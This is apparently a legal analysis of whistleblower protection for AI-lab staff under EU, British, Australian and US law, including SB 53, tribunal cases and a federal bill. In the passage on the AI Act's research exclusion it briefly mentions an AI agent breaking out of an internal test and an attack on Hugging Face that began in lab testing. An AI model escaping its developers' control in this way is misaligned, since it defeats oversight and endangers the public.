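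eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* sets out the timetable. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and states within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It reports on its follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For the tool's first eight months, confidentiality was the main safeguard, because the directive did not yet automatically protect people who reported breaches of the AI Act. Someone who reported in the spring of 2026 may still lack that protection, unless the report also concerned another covered law.

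### Dangers at a lab that the AI Act leaves out

Since August 2025, makers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce "systemic risks", protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. An employee in Paris who told the AI Office in October 2026 that her company had hidden a serious incident involving a released model would have a strong claim to protection.

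Her position would be weaker if the model had not been released. Article 2(8) of the amended Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. A lab could argue that an agent that breaks out of an internal test is still part of that test. The whistleblower could answer that the duty to assess systemic risks includes risks from development, and that the agent had reached the real world. The exclusion matters because some of the most serious reported failures, such as the attack on Hugging Face, began during tests inside a lab.

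The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes. A researcher who thinks a company is moving too fast, or that a design like GPT-6 Astra's makes a model's reasoning too hard to read, would have to connect that concern to a legal duty, for example by arguing that the company had not properly assessed the risk. The directive helps a little, because it protects people who reasonably but mistakenly believed a breach had occurred, and it treats conduct that defeats a rule's purpose as a breach.

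Most staff at the leading labs work in California. They can send a report to the AI Office from there, since the AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. But a European whistleblower law would give them little practical help if an American employer dismissed or smeared them in San Francisco.

### Detriment in British law

Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive. Its Employment Rights Act 1996 bars employers from subjecting a worker to "any detriment" for making a protected disclosure. The disclosure can concern a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety. A researcher in a lab's London office could therefore report a lawful but dangerous AI model to her manager, provided she reasonably believed that the model was likely to endanger people and that reporting it was in the public interest. The Act also voids any contract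 term that would prevent her from making a protected disclosure.

The rules are stricter for reports to outsiders. Parliament has approved a list of "prescribed persons", mostly regulators, who can receive reports in their own fields. Britain has no single AI regulator, so it is less obvious where to report for an AI researcher than for a doctor. Someone who tells a newspaper must usually show, among other things, that doing so was reasonable in all the circumstances.

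Under British law, a detriment is anything that a reasonable worker might see as a disadvantage and that the claimant does see as one. Crossland Solicitors' *Detriment and employer's rebuttal of employee's whistleblowing allegations* notes that the harm need not be physical, financial or of any particular severity. Tribunals do, however, ignore trivial complaints. The American test requires an act that might deter a reasonable worker from reporting, so the British test is easier to meet on paper.

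In *Fecitt v NHS Manchester* (2011), colleagues had mistreated nurses who reported that another nurse was exaggerating his qualifications. The Court of Appeal held that the employer was not automatically responsible for the colleagues' conduct, because the law did not make the colleagues themselves liable. Parliament changed the law in 2013 so that a whistleblower can bring a claim against a fellow worker who harms her in the course of the job, or against an agent who does so with the employer's authority, which could include a hired detective. The employer is also responsible, even if it did not know, unless it took all reasonable steps to prevent such conduct.

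In *Timis v Osipov* (2018), the Court of Appeal upheld a ruling that two directors of an oil company were personally liable, together with the company, for about £1.7 million after the company dismissed its chief executive for whistleblowing. In the Employment Tribunal case *Dr Susan Gilby v Countess of Chester Hospital NHS Foundation Trust* (2025), a former hospital chief executive won detriment claims against both the trust that had employed her and a second respondent. A judge had found earlier in the case that someone deleted emails from her work account without her knowledge.

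The Act defines a worker to include someone who "worked under" a contract that has since ended. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal allowed a former employee to claim over her old employer's treatment of her after she left, which she said included failing to give her a reference. The harm must still relate to employment. In the Tiplady case, a council worker lost because the council's disputed decisions affected her as a householder, not as its employee.

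Once a worker shows that she made a protected disclosure and suffered a detriment, the employer must show why it acted. It is liable if the disclosure "materially influences" its treatment of her, that is, more than trivially.

### Jesudason v Alder Hey

Edwin Jesudason was a surgeon at Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. Between 2009 and 2014 he accused the National Health Service (NHS) trust that ran it of serious failures in his department. The trust asked the Royal College of Surgeons to investigate. In July 2012 he won an injunction to stop a meeting at which the trust would have dismissed him, but that December he gave up his High Court case and resigned (Dyer, *Whistleblower abandons his case and resigns from Alder Hey Children’s Hospital*, 2012). According to *Whistleblowing* (Fuller and Larter, 2020), it had emerged in court that he had lied about leaking documents to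 the magazine *Private Eye*.

The Royal College's report found the department's care acceptable overall, but it suggested improvements and criticised how the trust had handled Jesudason's whistleblowing. After he resigned, Jesudason repeated his accusations to Channel 4, the BBC, professional bodies and the chair of a parliamentary committee. The trust's chairman then wrote to some of the people Jesudason had contacted, calling the allegations "completely without foundation" and accusing him of "weakening genuine whistleblowing". The chairman also mentioned that Jesudason's conduct had been reported to the General Medical Council, which can strike a doctor off the register.

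Jesudason claimed that these letters were a detriment. The employment tribunal disagreed, holding that the trust was only setting the record straight. An appeal tribunal upheld that decision, but in February 2020 the Court of Appeal rejected its reasoning. Sir Patrick Elias held that a damaging remark about a whistleblower is still a detriment even if the employer had a respectable motive. The letters hid the fact that some of Jesudason's complaints were justified, so readers would think he had made baseless accusations, perhaps in bad faith, which anyone could reasonably regard as damaging.

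Jesudason still lost, because the court considered the employer's motive when deciding a separate question, whether the trust had written the letters because of a protected disclosure. The original tribunal had accepted that some of his reports were protected, including one to the health regulator, the Care Quality Commission. But it found his approaches to the media and other outsiders unreasonable, since most of the complaints in them were old or false. Elias also rejected the argument that copies of a protected letter are protected when sent to other people. The chairman was therefore answering unprotected accusations. Elias concluded that the trust "was concerned with damage limitation" and that Jesudason being "in the direct line of fire" was not its reason for acting, according to *Court of Appeal considers causation and the reach of s.43G in Jesudason* (2020), written by Old Square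 Chambers, the chambers of the trust's barrister.

The trust needed some freedom to reply, because Jesudason had broadcast claims that were partly untrue, and Employment Cases Update's *Jesudason v Alder Hey Children's NHS Foundation Trust* (2020) records that the tribunal found him an unreliable witness. But the trust had commissioned the Royal College's report and knew what was in it, and the chairman misdescribed it to people who probably had not read it. Almost any employer could also give "damage limitation" as a reason for attacking a critic who has gone public.

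The ruling depended on the facts of the case, and it does not permit every misleading reply. If a British AI lab answered a researcher's newspaper interview by misstating its own test results, she could prove a detriment but might still lose because of the lab's reason for replying. If the lab also told reporters about her divorce, it would find that harder to defend as a rebuttal. Her case would also be stronger if she had made disclosures only to managers and a regulator, because the lab could not then claim to be answering unprotected ones.

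### Christopher Day's claim over press statements

In January 2014 Christopher Day, a junior doctor at a London hospital, warned that too few doctors were covering the wards at night. His employer, Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust, accepted that this and his other patient-safety reports were protected disclosures. He sued over how the trust had treated him and, after giving evidence, settled in October 2018 for no money. He then said publicly that the threat of having to pay the other side's legal costs had forced him to withdraw. Day sued again after the trust published three statements about the case and sent 18 letters to members of Parliament and local officials.

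The Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025) confirms that a true statement can be a detriment in some circumstances, but this did not help Day because he had complained only that the statements were false. The original tribunal did find a detriment in one passage, where the trust claimed to have decided before he withdrew not to pursue him for legal fees. Like Jesudason, Day lost on causation, because the tribunal found that the trust was responding to adverse publicity and was not materially influenced by his old disclosures.

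The appeal judge found two errors by the tribunal, though neither changed the result. The tribunal should have decided whether the trust's leaving the statements online after the Care Quality Commission raised concerns was a detriment. It was also wrong to hold that the claim fell outside the law because Day no longer worked at the trust. 5 Essex Chambers' *Whistleblowing detriments can still bite after the employment has terminated* (2025) points out that he had made his disclosures while still an employee. According to DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, the judge accepted that some claims by former employees will still fall outside the law.

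Day, like the Steiners, had problems with evidence. Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust had not told staff to preserve documents, disclosed the 18 letters late and denied the existence of a board meeting note that was later found. Its communications director deleted emails during the hearing. The tribunal criticised this conduct but thought a fair trial was still possible. It noted signs that the director was seriously unwell, but also that the deletion might have been deliberate. The trust later apologised, in *Employment Tribunal judgment in the case of Dr Chris Day*, for the wording of one press statement.

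### Australia and the TerraCom penalty

Section 1317ADA of Australia's Corporations Act defines detriment to include harassment or intimidation, psychological harm, damage to a person's property, reputation, business or finances, and "any other damage to a person". Section 1317AC prohibits anyone from causing detriment because they believe or suspect that someone has made, or could make, a protected disclosure, even if that is only part of their reason. The ban applies to any person, not just employers, so it could in principle cover a colleague, a detective or a stranger on social media.

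The disclosure can concern misconduct or "an improper state of affairs" at a company, or information that indicates a danger to the public. The public danger category would cover a worker who reports a hazardous AI model that breaks no law. Workers must normally report to the company's senior staff or a regulator, and disclosure to journalists has strict conditions.

TerraCom, a coal-mining company, was the first to pay a civil penalty under the current rules, which date from 2019. In August 2019 Justin Williams, a manager who had worked there for five weeks, told its chief executive and finance director that a laboratory was altering test results to make the company's coal look better. He lost his job the same day. The accounting firm PwC investigated for TerraCom's lawyers and found inconsistencies like those Williams had described, but could not establish the reason for them. It did not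 call his allegations unfounded.

TerraCom nevertheless told the stock exchange in February 2020 that his allegations were false and "totally unfounded". In an open letter published in two national newspapers in March, it said that an independent investigation had found no wrongdoing, that Williams had failed with similar claims against other mining companies, and that he had sued only after TerraCom refused his demands, including one for A$5 million, a figure that came from a confidential mediation. The stock exchange had refused to publish a proposed announcement, partly because it considered the language "emotive, intemperate or defamatory". TerraCom made a third statement in April, after the laboratory admitted that staff at some of its sites had altered almost half of their certificates without justification.

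The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies, sued TerraCom in 2023. TerraCom fought the case for two years, then admitted that the statements had caused Williams "hurt, humiliation, distress and embarrassment" and damaged his reputation. In *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v TerraCom Ltd (No 3)* (2025), Justice Jackman of the Federal Court of Australia approved an agreed penalty of A$7.5 million and A$1 million towards ASIC's costs. He said the penalty was at "very much the higher end" of the appropriate range, although he had no evidence that TerraCom had meant to hurt Williams or had profited from the statements.

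The maximum penalty for a company is the largest of three figures: 50,000 penalty units (A$10.5 million in 2020), three times any benefit it gained, or 10% of annual turnover. For TerraCom the limit was about A$24.5 million. The turnover figure is capped at 2.5 million units, or A$525 million at the 2020 rate. That is far more than a company risks under the Irish or Spanish law, and large enough to matter even to a leading AI company.

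TerraCom and Alder Hey both responded to press coverage by overstating what an independent investigation had found against a whistleblower. The legal tests explain less of the difference in outcome than they seem to, since a "more than trivial" influence is close to "part of the reason". Williams had reported to the right people inside TerraCom and then to ASIC, while a tribunal had found that the accusations Alder Hey was answering were unprotected. TerraCom also admitted its motive, so no judge had to infer it from disputed evidence. ASIC lost a separate case against four current and former TerraCom officers over their duties as officers, according to its *Proceedings dismissed against current and former TerraCom officers*.

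TerraCom tried to keep the PwC report from ASIC, arguing that it was confidential legal material. A judge held that the company had given up confidentiality by citing the investigation in public, although an appeal court later let it black out parts of the report. A lab in Australia that cites an internal investigation to discredit a researcher might also have to hand it over.

### Compensation for reputational harm

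The A$7.5 million went to the Australian government. Williams received nothing from the penalty case, and had sued TerraCom's directors and officers separately. Australian courts can order compensation or an apology. A whistleblower claiming compensation there needs only evidence suggesting a "reasonable possibility" of retaliation, and the other side must then disprove it. British tribunals can compensate for injured feelings when a detriment claim succeeds, and the EU directive requires full compensation for the harm a whistleblower suffers.

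But as of the start of December 2026, no case had come to light in which a court or tribunal applying any of these laws compensated a whistleblower specifically for online abuse or a damaged reputation. There may be one among the many tribunal rulings that get no publicity, or an award may have covered these harms without listing them separately. Menendez's award in the United States was partly for damage to his reputation, but an internal email caused that damage.

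## Laws and policies aimed at AI companies in the United States

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI labs since 1 January 2026. It covers certain reports of dangers even when no law has been broken. But it does not define retaliation and, unlike the EU directive, does not mention harassment, reputation or blacklisting. A researcher smeared by a lab would have to persuade a judge that the smear is retaliation, or rely on older California laws written for every industry.

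### Whom SB 53 protects, and for what

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted only two companies publicly known to have passed the computing threshold, OpenAI and xAI, of which only OpenAI was large. xAI has since become a subsidiary of SpaceX, whose revenue probably makes xAI a large developer too.

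The main whistleblower rules are in section 1107.1 of the Labor Code. To use them, a person has to meet three conditions:

1. **Job.** She is an employee "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and the theft of a model's trained parameters if it causes harm.
2. **Subject.** She has reasonable cause to believe that her information reveals a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules.
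3. **Recipient.** She tells California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or the equivalent of a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

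These limits exclude some serious dangers. The Institute for Law & AI points out that a risk of 49 deaths is apparently too small, and that hundreds of deaths in separate incidents might not count either. A human-directed cyberattack of any size falls outside the definition unless the model also escapes control. An engineer who feared that her lab's agents might break into a few companies and steal $20 million would not have a catastrophic risk to report under this definition.

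The engineer might still have a protected disclosure under the transparency rules. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Frontier developers also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If her lab had announced that its agents could not reach the internet, knowing that they could, she could report the false statement. This part of the law may be more useful than the catastrophic-risk part, because an employee can compare a published promise with what the company did without estimating the chance of mass death.

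SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for such a report, and from using a policy or contract to prevent one. A lab therefore could not use a non-disparagement clause to stop a safety researcher from writing to the attorney general. It could still enforce the clause if she gave an interview, because journalists are not on the law's list of recipients. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on the list either, and the Institute doubts that "federal authority" includes members of Congress. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 may well have held covered jobs, but their conversations with outside safety groups would not have counted as protected reports.

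Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports. They have to update the person who reported each month and tell their officers and directors about the reports each quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom a report accuses. The Institute notes that the law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who used the channel. It also notes that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel but needs reasonable cause to claim protection from retaliation. If her report was honest but poorly founded, the company could unmask and punish her without breaching section 1107.1.

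A court can order a company to stop retaliating before the case is over. The employee needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal. Such an order could help a researcher whom a lab had suspended or shut out of its systems, but it would help less against a press campaign because courts are reluctant to forbid speech before a trial.

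The financial penalties are small. A large developer that breaks the transparency rules faces a penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek. According to the Institute, the maximum penalty for retaliation is still the Labor Code's usual $10,000 per violation, although an employee can also sue for damages and legal fees.

### The dispute over the September 2025 amendments

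State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote a broader bill than the one that passed. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes protection for "employees and contractors". Amendments made between 2 and 5 September 2025 limited the new protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the bill.

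San Francisco Public Press, a non-profit news outlet, reported that the change excluded thousands of junior and mid-level staff, as well as freelancers, temporary workers, outside partners and board members. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports technology whistleblowers, called the narrowing "concerning". Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a risk was large enough to report. An expert panel commissioned by the governor had recommended also protecting contractors and third parties.

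Sunny Gandhi of Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version. He said the labs worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting too many people might lead more of them to use the protection unfairly. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the amendments, and his office declined to say who had taken part in the negotiations. It acknowledged that he had talked to TechNet, a trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before publicly supporting the bill.

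Gandhi's argument would be stronger if SB 53 protected leaks to the press. It protects only reports to the company's own staff and government officials, and the state's public-records law does not apply to those reports. A contractor who told the attorney general about a dangerous model would not be giving the model's design to a competitor. Labs also use contractors for work such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, so the law excludes people well placed to notice a problem.

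The Public Press is partly wrong to say that SB 53 generally protects employees only after harm has happened, apart from those who predict a catastrophe. The law's list of completed harms defines critical safety incidents, and for whistleblowers it mainly determines who holds a covered job. Wiener was right that an employee could report "before or after" harm, provided that the danger was catastrophic or involved a breach of the law. Ordinary staff also keep their existing right to report any breach of law, including SB 53.

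It is unclear how many employees have the extra protection. The Institute thinks a court could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model parameters can be a critical safety incident, or only the safety team. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, still calls the law a step forward because it recognises that staff need a secure channel and must learn their rights. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* is more hopeful, provided the state builds the expertise to judge technical reports. The attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert.

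### The general whistleblower statute

Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry, but only if they report a suspected breach of law, so a lawful but dangerous model falls outside it. Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024) reproduces the text, which is broader than SB 53 in several other ways:

- It binds the employer and "any person acting on behalf of the employer", which could include a detective or a public-relations firm.
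- It covers an employee whom the employer merely believes has reported something, or might do so. SB 53 refers only to retaliation "for disclosing", so an innocent suspect in a leak inquiry has a clearer claim under the older statute.
- It forbids an employer from punishing a worker because a family member made a report. In the AI industry, where couples sometimes work for the same lab, that closes one way of putting pressure on a whistleblower.
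- It treats some companies that use workers from a staffing agency as their employer, so an agency worker at a lab may have a claim even though an independent consultant does not.

The statute does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching the confidentiality of trade secrets. A lab could use this exception against someone who handed over a model's design along with evidence of a crime. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity from trade-secret lawsuits if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law, but it does not expressly protect their jobs. SB 53 has no trade-secret exception for the reports it protects.

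Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.6* sets out the same burden of proof as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The employee must show that the report contributed to the harm, and the employer then has the heavier burden of proving "legitimate, independent reasons" for its action. SB 53 uses almost the same words.

The courts took years to apply this rule consistently. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc.* (2022), a salesman said his manager had told him to spoil slow-selling paint by mixing it to the wrong colour, so that PPG would not have to buy it back from a shop. PPG dismissed him, citing poor sales. Many courts had required employees in his position to prove that the employer's reason was false. The California Supreme Court held that they do not have to. Even if his sales were poor, he could win if reporting the instruction had contributed to his dismissal and PPG could not prove that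 it would have dismissed him anyway.

According to the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination*, section 98.6 of the Labor Code creates a rebuttable presumption of retaliation if an employer acts against a worker within 90 days of certain protected activities. Section 98.6 refers to the chapter of the code that contains section 1102.5, but the legislature put SB 53's rules in a new chapter. The presumption may therefore not extend to someone who reports a catastrophic risk without alleging a breach of law.

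### Smears, leaked names and strangers in California

Section 1102.5 does not define retaliation either, so what counts depends on how California's judges understand adverse action. In *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* (2005), a case under the state's discrimination law, the California Supreme Court adopted a "materiality" test, under which the employer's conduct must materially affect the terms and conditions of employment. This is narrower than the "deterrence" test the court rejected, which was like the one that later helped Anthony Menendez against Halliburton. A state appeals court applied the materiality test to section 1102.5 later in 2005, and judges will probably use it for SB 53 as well.

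Much unpleasant treatment does not meet the test. Justia's *CACI No. 2509. “Adverse Employment Action” Explained*, a guide to California's standard jury instructions, quotes the state Supreme Court's statement that neither an offensive remark nor "a pattern of social slights" by managers or colleagues is enough. But judges consider the whole course of treatment, and harm to a worker's prospects can count.

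Suppose a safety researcher reports a catastrophic risk to the attorney general and keeps her job, but the lab then tells the press that she stole documents. She should be able to show a material effect, since few managers would promote someone accused of theft or give her sensitive work. The lab could defend itself by proving that it would have made the accusation even if she had not reported the risk. If an executive merely called her naive in a meeting, she would probably have no claim.

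If the lab leaked only her name, as Halliburton did with Menendez, her claim would be weaker than his. Colleagues might avoid her, but shunning looks much like the social slights the court rejected. Her claim would be stronger with evidence of lost projects, a worse performance review or exclusion from meetings she needed to attend. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Retaliation and Discrimination Complaints* gives examples of adverse action such as demotion, cuts in pay or hours, and refusal to promote. Leaking a name is not among its examples, though the list is not complete.

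Neither statute would cover harassment by strangers, because SB 53 binds the developer and section 1102.5 binds only the employer and people acting for it. If the lab paid someone to send abusive messages, the employee who reported the incident could sue the lab, but she would need to find evidence of the payment and show how the abuse affected her work.

Both statutes protect an "employee", so it is uncertain whether a former researcher could sue over a smear that began after she left. But section 1102.5 forbids an employer from retaliating against an employee for a report she made in an earlier job, so a second lab that hired her could not legally punish her for reporting the first.

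### Lies to the next employer

Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1050*, it is a misdemeanour for a former employer to use "any misrepresentation" to prevent, or try to prevent, a worker from getting another job, whether the worker was dismissed or left voluntarily. The worker does not have to have reported anything, so it does not matter what a report was about or who received it.

Under *Labor Code section 1054* (Public.Law), the worker can also sue for three times the damage without a prior criminal conviction. If a false warning cost a researcher her job and $300,000 in pay, she could recover $900,000, far more than the $10,000 penalty for retaliation. She may not be able to collect punitive damages as well, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers.

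The ban covers only false or misleading statements. A lab that truthfully told a competitor that it dismissed a researcher for using disappearing messages would not break it, even if the reason was petty. According to California Business Lawyer & Corporate Lawyer's *Labor Code § 1050. Misrepresentation preventing former employee from obtaining employment; Misdemeanor*, courts have applied the section only to misrepresentations made to prospective employers other than the former one. A false claim made in a phone call to a rival lab fits that description. A false statement to a newspaper fits it less well, even though every rival lab may read it, and the worker might have to rely on defamation law instead.

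She also has to learn about the call, as with any blacklisting. The section therefore helps most when someone at the second company is willing to talk, or when the warning is in an email that a court can order the company to produce.

### Devin Kim's suit against xAI

In SB 53's first months, no court is known to have ruled on its whistleblower rules. A pending case against xAI illustrates what an AI worker has to argue without those rules. Devin Kim joined the company in 2024 and later led work on tools for post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training. He sued in a California state court on 9 June 2026, according to *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* (Berg, 2026).

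Kim says he repeatedly warned managers about Grok, xAI's chatbot. The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* quotes his complaint that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed that the Company would commit unlawful acts", from encouraging discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. He blames his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, and says Musk had wanted proper safety testing. Financial Express' *Is Grok unsafe?* reports his claim that Ba told him "AI will kill us all anyway". In mid-September 2025, shortly before Kim was due to present his safety findings, Ba allegedly called him into his office and fired him, saying they should go their separate ways.

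Neither xAI nor SpaceX, which Kim is also suing, had commented when these reports appeared. xAI had earlier apologised after Grok praised Hitler, which it blamed on old code and manipulation by users. Ba left the company in February 2026. Kim filed his suit three days before SpaceX's planned stock-market flotation, when bad publicity could do the most damage, but the timing does not affect whether his account is true.

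SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, more than three months after Kim lost his job. He is suing for retaliation and wrongful discharge under other California law, which explains why the complaint describes bad safety practice as leading to illegal acts. Under section 1102.5, he must show that he reasonably believed his information revealed a breach of law, and xAI may argue that he was predicting future breaches or objecting to a policy. Kim also alleges that Ba misrepresented measurements of the model Grok Code 1 to avoid an audit that EU rules required. This accusation is more specific, but section 1102.5 refers to state and federal statutes and to local, state and federal rules, not to European law.

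SB 53 would have suited some of his warnings better, since the catastrophic risks it covers include expert help with weapons of mass destruction. It would also have raised the question of whether an engineer in charge of post-training tools is "responsible" for addressing critical safety incidents. In either case, it would help that he told his supervisor directly, because xAI could hardly deny knowing what he had said.

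The complaint, as reported, is about a dismissal and does not describe a smear or a blacklist. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, named Kim its president the week before he sued.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

State AI laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the US attorney general to sue to overturn state rules on AI, according to the Public Press. The order cannot repeal SB 53 by itself, because a court or Congress would have to do that. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. Section 1102.5 is safer because it is a general employment law and does not regulate AI.

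The main federal proposal is the Artificial Intelligence Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees of AI companies, and independent contractors, who report an "AI violation" or a security weakness that might allow someone to steal AI technology or a foreign entity to acquire it. An AI violation is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

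The second half of that definition matters most for safety researchers. It would cover dangers that break no law, with no minimum number of deaths, and would protect a worker whose belief was reasonable even if mistaken. The worker would have to show that the company had responded badly to the danger, so a researcher who objected to a risk that managers had studied and reduced might not qualify. Protected reports would include those made to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress and the worker's own managers, but not those made to the press.

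The bill would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, "threaten" or "harass" a covered person, much as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for workers who report fraud. Courts would still have to decide how much abuse amounts to harassment, and whether the term covers a campaign conducted outside work. The bill would also protect former employees. Appeals courts have divided over whether the False Claims Act does so, and the bill would settle that question at least for AI workers.

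The procedure would follow the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. A worker would file a complaint with the Labor Department and could seek a jury trial in federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A worker who won could get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs. As with Dodd-Frank, the double pay would not help someone who had kept her salary, so the compensation for other losses would matter more to the target of a smear.

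| | SB 53 | Section 1102.5 | Federal bill as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | All employees | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| Reports of lawful danger | Only catastrophic risks | No | Yes, if the company failed to respond appropriately |
| Conduct it forbids | Retaliation, undefined | Retaliation, undefined | Retaliation, including threats and harassment |
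| Special remedies | Quick court orders | Penalty of up to $10,000, paid to the worker | Double lost pay |

No contract or company policy could waive these rights, and a company could not force a worker into private arbitration over her claim. As under the EU directive, these protections would cover reports to the authorities but probably not a memoir like Sarah Wynn-Williams's.

In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) urge Congress to broaden the current proposals. They point to Ryan Beiermeister's dismissal from OpenAI and argue that "almost no one can prove" it was retaliation. Broader coverage would not entirely solve that problem, since the company would still hold most of the evidence about its reasons for the dismissal.

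In late September 2026, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can stop by objecting. Legal 500 described the bill as still pending on 5 November. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, the Public Press reported when the governor signed the act in December 2025. The existing law protects workers who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The danger need not be catastrophic, and since 2022 the law has covered former employees and many independent contractors. It also bars employers from acting to damage a former employee's current or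 future job prospects, which makes it better suited than SB 53 to addressing blacklisting.

The Illinois Whistleblower Act protects workers who report in good faith a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, so they likewise do not have to depend on the state's AI measure, SB 315. Amendments in force since January 2025 define retaliation to include an act outside employment that would dissuade a reasonable worker from reporting. A public smear could meet that definition even if the worker's pay and duties stayed the same. Researchers in California, however, could not usually rely on either state's law.

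### What a company's own policy can add

SB 53 does not require a lab to name harassment and discrediting as retaliation, cover people who have left, or promise not to search for the author of an anonymous report, but a lab could include all three in its own policy. The law requires large developers to provide a "reasonable" internal process for covered employees but does not define "reasonable". The Institute for Law & AI notes that a company could put its own lawyers in charge of the process, although their duty is to the company and not to the person who reports.

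Whether a promise binds the company depends partly on where it appears. In California, a staff policy can become part of an employment contract, but employers often state that their policies are not contracts, and courts allow them to withdraw many policies after reasonable notice. A former employee may find it even harder to enforce a policy that the company changed after she left. A promise in a signed exit agreement protects her better, because the company cannot change it without her consent.

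SB 53 can also make a lab's promises enforceable, because it requires large developers to comply with their published safety frameworks, which must describe their internal governance practices. If a lab's framework banned harassing or discrediting whistleblowers and an executive then smeared one, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. The whistleblower could not bring that case herself, but section 1102.5 would protect any employee who reported the violation.
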